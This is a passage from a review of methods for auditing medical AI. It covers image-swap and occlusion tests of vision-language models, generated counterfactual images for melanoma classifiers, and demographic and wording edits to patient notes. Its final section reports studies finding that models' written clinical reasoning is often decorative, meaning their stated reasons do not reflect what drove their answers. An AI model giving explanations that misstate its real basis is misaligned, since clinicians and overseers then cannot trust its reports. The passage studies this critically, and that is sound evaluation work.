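A system that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a UAR of 100 and an OFR of 0, so its premium is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. A system that tosses a coin for every film also has a premium of zero, because it changes half its answers after either swap. Its OFR would be 50%, about the same as MedGemma's, so the OFR means little on its own.

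For yes-or-no questions, the premium equals the sensitivity plus the specificity on the new films, minus 100. An answer that stays the same after the same-label swap is correct for the new film, and so is an answer that changes after the opposite-label swap. Each question brings in one new film with the finding and one without, so UAR and OFR add up to the sensitivity plus the specificity. A model that always gives the same answer has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, or the reverse, so its premium is again zero.

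MedGemma's premium of 29.6 thus corresponds to a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 64.8%. A low premium can mean that a system ignores the film or that it reads films badly, and we can't tell which from the premium alone. A premium of 100 is also not a realistic expectation. A radiologist who correctly read 86% of a set of films, half of which had the finding, would have a premium of about 72.

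### Three kinds of behaviour

| System | Input | UAR | OFR | Premium | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers | Film | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 |
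| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |

The accuracy column covers all the questions, except for the RAD-DINO classifiers, which could answer only the 1,852 questions about findings. Gemma's premium differs slightly from the formula's result because Gemma declined to answer some questions after an image swap.

Lotfinia and colleagues class the top four systems as using the image. LLaVA-Med did not use it, and answered "yes" to all 2,513 questions it answered. Mistral fell between these groups. It changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it didn't, so the changes did not track the disease. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about films from another hospital.

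The verdicts on LLaVA-Med and Mistral may apply only to the copies tested. The researchers used a compressed 4-bit copy of Mistral and a converted copy of LLaVA-Med, and compared neither with the original software. With a shorter prompt, LLaVA-Med mostly returned nothing. The few answers the scoring program found were "No" taken from phrases like "The chest No. is a reference number", which a working model would probably not write.

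The text-only MedGemma scored 55.3% without receiving any films, higher than two of the vision-language models did. On the 452 questions where the finding is always present, it scored 91.8%, which is 4.5 points better than Gemma on the questions both answered. It scored this high because it answered "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. On the 1,400 questions with mixed answers, it scored 46.4%, while always answering "no" would have scored 53.6%. The 55.3% leaves out questions the model declined to answer, and counting those as wrong lowers it to 49.8%.

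The films did help on the 1,976 questions that require one, where Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's. But almost all of this advantage came from questions about findings. When the task was to judge a sentence from a report, the balanced accuracy of Gemma and Qwen was within a point of the text-only model's, which is a poor sign for using such models to check reports.

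### Using the film for the wrong reason

A high premium shows that the answer depends on something in the film, but that could still be a scanner mark. The toy model, which decides by a mark that agrees with the disease on 90% of films, would change 10% of its correct answers after a same-label swap and 90% after an opposite-label swap. Its premium would be 90 − 10 = 80, almost twice that of the best system in the audit.

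The swaps are open to this error because the researchers matched the new films only on the finding being asked about. The patient's other diseases, any tubes and drains, and the direction of the X-ray beam could all differ. Hospitals often film their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that sends the beam from front to back, so the view predicts disease. On the 680 questions where both replacement films had the same view as the original, the premiums of the four image users ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all questions. Some of the original premium may therefore have come from the view, although the 680 questions may also differ in other ways. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on drains or the type of scanner could match the films on those too.

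### Hiding the marked region

Covering the evidence tests more directly whether a model uses the right part of the film. For the 452 films with a box, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box and counted how many correct answers changed. As controls, they blacked out an area of the same size either in a far corner of the film or at a comparable position in the chest, usually the box's mirror image on the other side.

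| System | Marked region | Comparable position | Far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO classifiers | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

The corner is a weak control because it often contains little of the patient. Covering the marked region changed Qwen's answers only 4 percentage points more often than covering the comparable position, and the confidence interval for that difference almost reaches zero.

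The RAD-DINO classifiers had the highest premium in the swap test, but the black boxes hardly changed their output. The classifiers may have used evidence outside the box, since there was often plenty of it. In 176 of the 452 cases, radiologists had drawn more than one box for the finding and the researchers covered only one. Two radiologists also reviewed a sample of 120 boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

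Radiologists also answered questions about the same altered films. When the marked region was hidden, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and another changed only 13.3%, while the three vision-language models that use the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. An expert can evidently keep most answers without seeing that region. The radiologists' figures may be too low, though, because black rectangles appeared only on films that showed the finding, and each radiologist saw the same film several times.

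### Confidence

Lotfinia and colleagues covered the marked region of the image and compared the correct answers that changed with those that did not. In all four models that used the image, confidence was lower for the answers that changed. For example, it was 82.3% against 93.5% for Qwen and 97.9% against 99.7% for Gemma. A hospital might hope for the opposite, with models more confident when their answers rest on the image.

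This comparison is weaker than it looks because an answer changes only if the model's score crosses the threshold, which happens more easily when the score starts close to it. If covering the region lowered every score by the same amount, the low-confidence answers would change and the high-confidence ones would not, even though all of them depended on the region equally. Measuring how far the score falls would avoid this problem. The confidence scores are also hard to trust because the systems' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 80.7% and 98.0%.

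### Against radiologists

Two radiologists answered the same questions for 200 films, half of them with the finding. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The main weakness of the systems that use the image was false alarms. They reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the films without it. The radiologists saw sharper images, at 512 × 512 pixels instead of 224 × 224, which may explain part of the gap.

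A further set of 80 films shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. Every film had the finding, and the researchers deliberately included many that other models had got wrong. Three radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%. The text-only MedGemma scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med, which answers "yes" to every question, scored 100%.

### Taking the image away

Most studies use a simpler test, in which they remove the image and measure how far accuracy falls, but the result depends on how a model answers without the image. In the chest X-ray audit, when the film was replaced with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that use the image answered only "no" to questions about findings, if they answered at all. Gemma usually refused, on the grounds that the photograph contained no chest.

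Of the 1,852 questions about findings, 1,102 have the answer "yes". If a model that is right 65% of the time with the film answered "no" whenever the film was missing, its accuracy would fall to 40.5%, a loss of 24.5 points. If it answered "yes" instead, its accuracy would fall to 59.5%, a loss of only 5.5 points. The model could be using the films in the same way in both cases.

This has probably affected published results. In *LiteMedCoT-VL*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) removed the images from PMC-VQA, a set of four-option medical questions. SmolVLM2-2.2B's accuracy fell from 41.5% to 21.9%, the largest drop among five small models, and InternVL2-2B's fell from 31.7% to 21.9%. Option A is right for 21.9% of the questions, so both models most likely answered A every time. The researchers suggest that the models defaulted to the most common option, but that is B, which is right for 31.9%.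 If they had defaulted to B, SmolVLM2 would have lost about 10 points instead of 20, and InternVL2 would have lost nothing.

The evidence of image use is better for Qwen3-VL-4B. It scored 53.9% with the images, far above what any constant answer would score, and 36.5% without them. Ma and colleagues also conclude that their own fine-tuned model relies on image content, but they did not include it in this test.

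Gradual blurring has a related problem. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* blurred ordinary photographs in seven steps and tracked the answers that never changed. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, while the unchanged answers, about half of the total, were still 93.3% accurate. The paper treats this as credit for answers that do not respond to the lost detail, but an unchanged answer is exactly as accurate as it was on the sharp photograph, where overall accuracy was already 92.7%. If the model drifts towards "no" as the picture blurs, its original "no" answers will survive, including those it based on the photograph.

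Researchers learn more from removing the image when they track each question separately. *JMed48k* (2026) sorts 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing exams into those a model gets right with and without the image, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. The overall score may change little even if many questions fall into the two middle groups, because the gains and losses cancel out. The effect of removing the image also depends on the type of question. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model fine-tuned on questions about surgical images scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it when asked what action was taking place. On questions that required it to work out spatial relations in the anatomy, it scored 11.1 without the image, but 20.3 with the image even after the researchers had reworded the questions to contain fewer hints.

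A small gain from images can also occur because accuracy was already high without them. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, images raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 71% to 85%, while physicians, who had more room to improve, went from about 40% to 79%.

### Similar images and reworded questions

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a very similar one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical tests but by 48 to 61 points on tests with everyday pictures and charts. If we take these results at face value, medical questions hardly require the image.

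This is doubtful because of how they chose the similar images. They looked for the nearest image with a different recorded answer, but each image in these collections comes with its own question. A film recorded as "no" for a fracture could replace one recorded as "yes" for an enlarged heart, even if the heart is enlarged in both. The model would then be correct to keep answering "yes". Similarity reached 1.00 in the training pairs they built this way, so some replacements were probably the same picture attached to another question. The opposite-label swap avoids this error because it uses the label for the finding the question is about.

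*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. It compared three models on 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, and found that a model can answer consistently because it relies little on the image.

| Model | Answer changes when reworded | Answer stays the same with a blank image | Answer changes with another patient's film |
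|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent model and the least affected by removing the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a trade-off between consistency and use of the image, but three models are limited evidence, and CheXagent did worse than MedGemma-4B on all three measures.

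The last column is hard to interpret because the other patient was picked at random, regardless of label. If 10% of patients have a finding, two random patients differ on it in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, so a perfect model would change only 18% of its answers. A figure of 19.6% could come from an excellent model or a poor one.

### Unusual anatomy

Images of rare anatomy test the same conflict with real patients, because they show that the usual answer is wrong. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matched 100 images of unusual anatomy with 100 typical ones. Across 25 models, accuracy averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. Three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%, so the unusual images were only slightly harder for them.

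When the models made errors, they tended to describe textbook anatomy. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, they reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time, and for hands with extra fingers they counted five 74% of the time. Model size made little difference to accuracy on unusual anatomy, which was 25.0% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 25.9% for one with over a hundred times as many parameters. Warning the models about rare variants raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most of them, while longer reasoning had little effect. The best-known models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

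Such errors are strong evidence that expectations can outweigh the image, but they do not show that the models ignored it. A model may also have trouble recognising a fused kidney because its training data contained few examples. Mayer and colleagues found that when they reversed the expectation suggested by the wording, the gap between typical and unusual images also reversed, which suggests that the text is a large part of the cause.

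Written histories can mislead a model in a similar way. *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* describes bone tumour cases in which the patient's history or retrieved text seemed to outweigh obvious signs of cancer, including a 13 cm mass. The images were smartphone photographs of a screen, with glare and distortion, so relying on the text may have been reasonable. The study had no clean images for comparison.

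### Where the image loses its influence

Kale and Bajwa described Qwen's missed pneumothoraces as "suppressed at the output". For that to be true, the evidence would have to reach the model's later layers and be overridden there by something else. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* looked for a point where this happens in general-purpose models, using pairs of pictures such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited ostrich with three. The smaller Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited one.

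Probes could often recover the true count from the middle layers. To find out at which layers this information affects the answer, the researchers measured how far the edit shifted each layer's probe reading from the familiar count towards the true one, and compared this with the shift in the model's output. The two shifts were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23 (slope 0.12) but closely related in layers 24 to 35 (slope 0.88).

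They then took the activation at the last position of the prompt from the run on the edited picture and patched it into the run on the normal one, one layer at a time. They measured the effect as the change in the edited count's score relative to the familiar count's. The effect was 0.067 at layer 26, jumped to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the end. Nearly all of the jump came from layer 27's attention step, where a position collects information from other positions.

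Part of this pattern follows from the method. Copying the last position's activation at the final layer reproduces the answer to the edited picture exactly, so the effect must reach its full size by that layer in any model. Later layers can also overwrite a copy made at a middle layer, as Huang and Chang suspected in their shape-counting model. This makes the late finish uninformative, though not the abrupt rise at layer 27. The full effect is also strikingly small. Even the complete edited picture produced a change of only 0.301, which multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by about 1.35.

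*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about the middle layers. In three other general-purpose models, probes again found correct answers that the models did not give, but patching those layers did not change the output. Only one component affected the output, an attention head in the model InternVL3, and the answer was not encoded there. The paper therefore treats the readable answers as a correlation, but leaves open that finer patching might show an effect.

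Both studies found that a readable answer in the middle of a model has little influence on the output. This finding does not justify the word "suppressed", which implies that the model was about to use the evidence and something stopped it. Neither study used medical images, so we do not yet know whether the same happens when a model misses a pneumothorax.

### Training for image use

If a model can score well without the image, ordinary training does little to make it use the image. Zafar and colleagues tried to change this by training a model called CORAL with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and another 0.5 if the answer changed when they swapped in a similar image that had a different recorded answer. They compared CORAL with the model they started from and with two versions that other researchers had trained only to give correct answers. The table shows results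 on 400 medical questions.

| Model | Accuracy, real image | Accuracy, shuffled image | Accuracy, no image | Same answer when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| Trained on text questions | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

CORAL's accuracy was almost 7 points higher than the original model's with the real image and 16 points higher with no image. Part of the 16-point gain may come from CORAL answering more often when it has no image. The researchers also shuffled images by rearranging small squares within them. The advantage of a real image over a shuffled one grew from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but the confidence interval for this increase includes zero. CORAL also gave the same answer to the real and shuffled images much more often than the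 original model did, although the training was meant to make this less common.

Zafar and colleagues put more weight on the share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one, which fell from 14.0% to 6.0% after training. However, a model that never changes its answer would score 0% on this measure. The opposite share, questions that the model got right with the real image but wrong with the shuffled one, can be calculated from the published figures by adding the accuracy advantage to the first share. It fell from 12.8 + 14.0 = 26.8% to 16.5 + 6.0 = 22.5%. By that count, the model needed the real image to answer correctly on fewer questions after training than before. The researchers report the unfavourable shuffling result, call the method incomplete and acknowledge that the training and test questions come from overlapping collections.

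Rewarding only correct answers seems to have been worse. The version trained on image questions was barely more accurate with the image than without it. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, summarised in Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, also found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on medical questions while weakening the link to the image. So a better benchmark score after training, such as the 8.93% relative improvement that *CheXPO* (2025) reports for chest X-rays, does not by itself show that a model uses the image more.

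Another option is to adjust a model's internal activations. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in MedGemma-4B that responds to how a question is phrased. When they held this feature at a fixed value, 31% fewer answers changed when questions were reworded, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. They report that the model also relied less on the text.

The largest improvement came from the pictures of animals. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* trained the smaller Qwen model on pairs of normal and edited pictures, which raised the model's accuracy on the analysed pairs from 11.6% to 65.2%. The training pictures came from the same collection, so the model may partly have learned those pictures. But these pairs, unlike CORAL's, kept the question the same and changed the one detail that decided the answer. Ordinary chest films do not come in such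 pairs, because two patients differ in much more than a single finding.

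## Counterfactual patients: generated images and rewritten notes

The ideal test of whether a model uses a piece of information would compare two versions of the same patient that differ only in that information. Let x be an X-ray that shows an effusion, x′ the X-ray the same patient would have had without it, and f(x) the model's score for x. The effect of the effusion on the score is then f(x) − f(x′), but nobody can take the second X-ray. An X-ray taken after doctors drain the fluid comes close, but the patient may now have a drain, which is another difference. Using another patient's X-ray would introduce many other differences, so some auditors create the counterfactual themselves by generating an image or rewriting a note.

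For some attributes, even the ideal counterfactual is unclear. Men's and women's chest X-rays differ in breast tissue, heart size and ribcage shape, so an auditor who wants to change "only the sex" has to decide which of these differences to include. In a written note, the auditor can change a single word, but the rest of the note may no longer be consistent with it.

### Changing an image until the answer changes

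DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers that separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps for the public. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The audit has five steps:

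1. Train a generator for one classifier. It receives an image and a target score, and returns an altered image. Training rewards it if a second network cannot tell the result from a real image, if the classifier gives the target score, and if the generator can turn the altered image back into the original.
2. From each real image, generate one version that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
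3. Discard pairs that fail to do this or that contain visible artefacts.
4. Show the remaining pairs to two dermatologists, who do not know which version is which, and ask them what differs.
5. Count how often each feature differs, and in which direction.

The researchers trained two generators for each of the five classifiers, one on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying skin scope, and one on ordinary clinical photographs. For each classifier, the dermatologists compared pairs made from 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs. They first described the differences in their own words, so nobody had to list the suspected cues in advance.

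The most common difference was a darker lesion, which appeared in most pairs for every classifier. Darker lesions usually moved the prediction towards melanoma, as they would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm, which rated darker lesions as more benign on dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data.

Hair, grooves, brown spots and a pink tint in the skin around the lesion also changed some classifiers' predictions, though not always in the same direction. In the clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with predictions of malignancy, most often for a classifier trained only on light skin. The generated images cannot show whether that classifier responds to skin tone or to dim lighting. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying because cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly.

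These counts do not measure the size of an effect. A feature may differ in many pairs because it is easy for the generator to draw or for dermatologists to see. The researchers therefore tested the pink tint separately, by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a fixed formula. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. No comparable tool could add or remove a pigment network without changing anything else, so the evidence for most of the other features depends on the generator.

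### When the generator changes too much

A generator learns from real images, in which features occur together. In the toy model, the classifier calls 500 films "effusion" because they carry the scanner mark, and 450 of those films also show fluid. If the generator is trained to make its "effusion" films resemble those 500, it will learn to add fluid as well as the mark. A physician comparing the films would then wrongly report that the classifier uses the fluid.

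DeGrave and colleagues started from a technique that gave the generator an incentive to add irrelevant features, because it compared each generated image with real images that had received the same prediction. They removed this incentive by comparing with real images regardless of their prediction. They conclude that every difference within a pair matters to the classifier, but their training does not guarantee this, because none of the three rewards prevents an irrelevant change that the generator can reverse.

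The problem is more direct if the auditor uses the generator to add a clinical sign rather than to change the classifier's answer. Suppose the generator adds an effusion to the toy model's 450 films with neither fluid nor mark, and also adds the mark to 90% of them because the two appeared together in training. The classifier will change its answer on 405 films, although it does not use fluid at all.

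Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, measured how serious this is. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, to draw skin lesions from seven scores, one for each sign on a melanoma checklist. They then raised one score from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six scores and the starting noise fixed. A second network, trained separately on experts' labels, measured what had changed in the image.

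Raising the pigmentation score increased the second network's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it increased the reading for a different sign, blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. Pigmentation was still one of the four better-performing scores, because raising it increased the pigmentation reading more than raising any of the other six scores did.

The researchers tested whether an audit with such an imperfect tool could still work by training control classifiers to detect one known sign each and checking whether the audit identified it. The first attempt failed. A classifier trained on the veil responded most to the scores for blood vessels and pigmentation. The veil was so rare that the "high" and "low" training groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels, so the classifier had probably learned to detect vessels instead. After the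 researchers matched the groups on the other six signs, the audit identified the right sign for all 16 new classifiers, which covered four signs. With labels from the second network, it did so for all 12 classifiers, which covered three of those signs, but there were too few matched pairs to test the fourth.

They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which gave the classifiers nothing useful to learn. Even so, 11 of them responded more to pigmentation than to the other three signs, so ranking the signs is not enough to tell whether a classifier has learned anything useful. The size of the response was more informative. It averaged 0.23 for the shuffled classifiers and 1.01 for six real melanoma classifiers, relative to the spread of each classifier's scores on real images.

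Across 15 melanoma classifiers trained on one collection, raising the pigmentation score increased the log-odds of melanoma by an average of 3.12, which multiplies the odds by about 23. For six classifiers trained on another collection, the increase was 4.01. Regression, the scar-like areas where a lesion has faded, had a clear effect in the first collection but not in the second.

It is less certain what the classifiers were responding to. In a rough breakdown of the pigmentation effect for six classifiers, the change in overall colour contributed about as much as the change in pigmentation, and the veil contributed much less. But together, the measured changes explained only 10–29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses. The safest reading is that the classifiers respond to darker, differently coloured lesions, which agrees with what the dermatologists saw in DeGrave and colleagues'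 images.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that a generator explains one opaque model with another. Their method needs no generator. For an image that the classifier calls healthy, it works as follows:

1. Find the most similar image that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Cover parts of that image in many combinations to find a small set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis on its own and whose removal changes the diagnosis.
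3. List the values of those pixels.
4. In the healthy image, move the pixels inside a small rectangle step by step towards the listed values. If the answer does not change, try a larger rectangle.

The researchers tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images, and compared it with two generative methods. Under tight limits on how different the edited image could look, the new method did best, changing the answer for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images. With looser limits, the generative methods changed more answers on the skin images, but altered the images substantially. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it searches for a small edit and stops when it finds one, while the generators learned to produce convincing images of the other class.

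A small edit shows how close an image is to the classifier's threshold and where a change is enough to cross it. It is less useful for naming a clinical sign, because the method keeps the values of the important pixels but not their arrangement. It can brighten a patch but can't draw a pigment network. Many image classifiers also change their classifications after tiny alterations that mean nothing to a physician. Kelly and colleagues regard exposing such weaknesses as the purpose of an audit. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

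A generated image can be more informative if the auditor wants to know which recognisable features matter, but somebody has to check the generator.

### Checking a generated patient

One way to check whether generated images look real is to ask clinicians to pick them out. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists who reviewed films one at a time detected few of the synthetic ones. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* describes a version more relevant to an audit, in which medical students and doctors see a real film beside an altered film of the same patient. Passing either test shows that an image looks real, but a realistic film edited to add an effusion can also have gained a scanner mark.

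An independent classifier can check for such unwanted changes, as Rahman and colleagues' second network did, but it has to be accurate. On images from another centre, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.92 for three of the signs but only 0.58 for telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one. It was also trained on the same labelled images as the network that supplied the generator's scores, so the two could make the same mistakes.

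The third check is whether the image still shows the same patient. Kelly and colleagues found that one generator's outputs resembled one another much more than the original images did, which suggests it was replacing each patient with a standard picture of disease. For a chest X-ray, an auditor could compare the ribs and old fractures before and after the edit, and use separate models to check that the patient's apparent age and sex have not changed.

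### Changing who the patient is

Text is easier to edit than images. Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the largest of these counterfactual tests, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that kept the clinical facts fixed and changed the description of the patient. TechTarget reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic, and that one of the 32 versions was a control. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, about six per model for each version of a case.

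According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. The pattern appeared in all nine models.

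With so many outputs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more than the p-value. A sixfold increase is large, but its consequences depend on the starting rate. It could mean a rise from 1% to 6% of patients or from 10% to 60%.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the biases varied with the model and the task. Qwen, for example, recommended transfer to another facility more often for uninsured patients and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication. Education had an effect less often than sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

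The test procedure can also affect the result. *Same Facts, Different Updates*, a 2026 study, asked models to divide medical resources between two people, then added one sentence about a patient and asked again. The models' behaviour depended on whether they could see their earlier answer. A model that sees both versions of a case may detect the comparison and make its answers consistent, which it could not do in a clinic, where it would see only one version.

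### Changing how the patient writes

A model that changes its answer when an auditor replaces "man" with "woman" may be responding to the patient's sex or to any change in the text. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) provide a way to tell which in *The Medium is the Message*. They took just over 200 patient messages about conditions not specific to one sex, made nine kinds of edit to them, and gave the results to four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3. Llama-3-8B, the smaller Llama model, then sorted all the answers by whether they advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

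To account for random sampling, the researchers ran the original messages repeatedly and subtracted the rate at which the advice changed between runs. The table shows the result, in percentage points, for advice on managing the problem at home.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
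| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Swapping the patient's gender and removing the capital letters each shifted the advice towards home care by 5.2 points. The swap turns men into women and women into men, so in a balanced sample, the effects of a preference for treating one sex at home should roughly cancel out. Much of the shift after the swap may therefore come from the edit itself, though an auditor who had tried only the swap might have concluded that the models use gender.

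The four edits at the top of the table are also the only ones the researchers made with a language model, again Llama-3-8B. They made the other five with simple text rules. The model's rewriting may have changed the messages more than the researchers intended, although they checked samples by hand.

Gourabathina and colleagues emphasise that the edits shifted the advice towards less care, including for patients whom clinicians would have told to seek it. But overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a fall in other errors must have offset the extra errors of this kind. Typing errors changed the advice in 7.0% more cases but increased changes towards home care by only 1.0 point. The researchers say they aimed to show that the answers change, not that they reliably change in one direction.

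After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. This is better evidence of a gender difference than the swap, because both groups received the same meaningless edit.

In a separate test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, seven of the edits lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, whether the model read a written case or took part in a simulated conversation. The similar effects are surprising because the edits were so different, ranging from swapping gender to adding capital letters. Running an unedited copy through the same software would help rule out a cause common to all the edited runs. The models are also old, and newer ones may cope better with untidy text.

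### When the answer should change

A model that never changed its answer when the patient's sex changed would be dangerous. Lower abdominal pain in a young woman may be an ectopic pregnancy, and a doctor who ignored her sex could miss it. The auditor has to decide which changes in the answer are justified before looking at the results, preferably by asking clinicians to answer both versions of each case.

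How much a patient attribute should affect a model's answer depends on the other evidence in the case. Suppose that, before testing, the risk of a disease is 2% in one group and 4% in another. After a test result that is 1,000 times more likely in patients with the disease than in those without it, the risks become 95.3% and 97.7%, so the group makes little difference. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) varied both the description of the patient and the amount of clinical detail in 100 synthetic cases. This design can show whether a model relies on identity even when the clinical facts should determine the answer.

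A treatment plan can also depend on things that should not affect the diagnosis. Housing does not change what a chest film shows, but a doctor may reasonably keep an unhoused patient in hospital if the alternative is recovering on the street. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences Omar and colleagues found. This is persuasive for the differences in imaging by income, but less so for the differences in urgent care by housing without case-by-case judgements.

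Vivid language may also help a doctor judge how much pain a patient is in, so a model that responds to it is not necessarily wrong. Extra spaces contain no medical information, so they are a better test of whether irrelevant details affect a model's output.

Whether a model should use race also depends on the task. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, consider a model that searches a patient's notes for evidence of a condition. The model should report what those notes contain, even if the condition is more common among Black patients. Like Petersen and colleagues, they do not want to remove race from every decision.

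### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Language models can explain their answers, and a clinician might hope to learn from the explanation whether race or a typing error influenced the answer. An explanation is faithful if the facts in it are the ones that influenced the answer. Auditors can test this by deleting a fact that the model cited and checking whether the answer changes, or by editing the input in a way that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions the edited detail.

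*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) deletes a cited fact from the note and checks whether the model's answer changes. The method is simple and works on commercial models, but an unchanged answer does not prove that the fact was irrelevant. If a note reports an effusion on both an X-ray and an ultrasound scan, deleting only one of the reports should not change the diagnosis.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. It applied 30 kinds of edit, such as reversing the severity of a symptom or deleting evidence, to both the questions and the models' written reasoning. In 72.9% of cases where the edit should have mattered clinically, both the reasoning and the answer stayed the same.

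This figure alone does not show that the reasoning is decorative. If a model overlooks a changed symptom, its reasoning and answer will both stay the same, even if the answer depends on the reasoning. The other two results are more direct evidence. Corrupting the written reasoning did not change accuracy, and neither did telling the models to answer without it. The models therefore did not need the written steps to answer these questions correctly, though they may need them more for harder cases.

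Removing individual steps gives similar results. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study by Afolabi and colleagues in which only about 10% of the steps affected the answer on their own, and removing a step helped about as often as it hurt. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) points out that masking one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the answer depends on the steps, because several steps may matter together. For example, if two steps each lead to the right diagnosis, removing either one would leave the answer unchanged, and neither would seem to matter.

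### Tracing race and sex inside a language model

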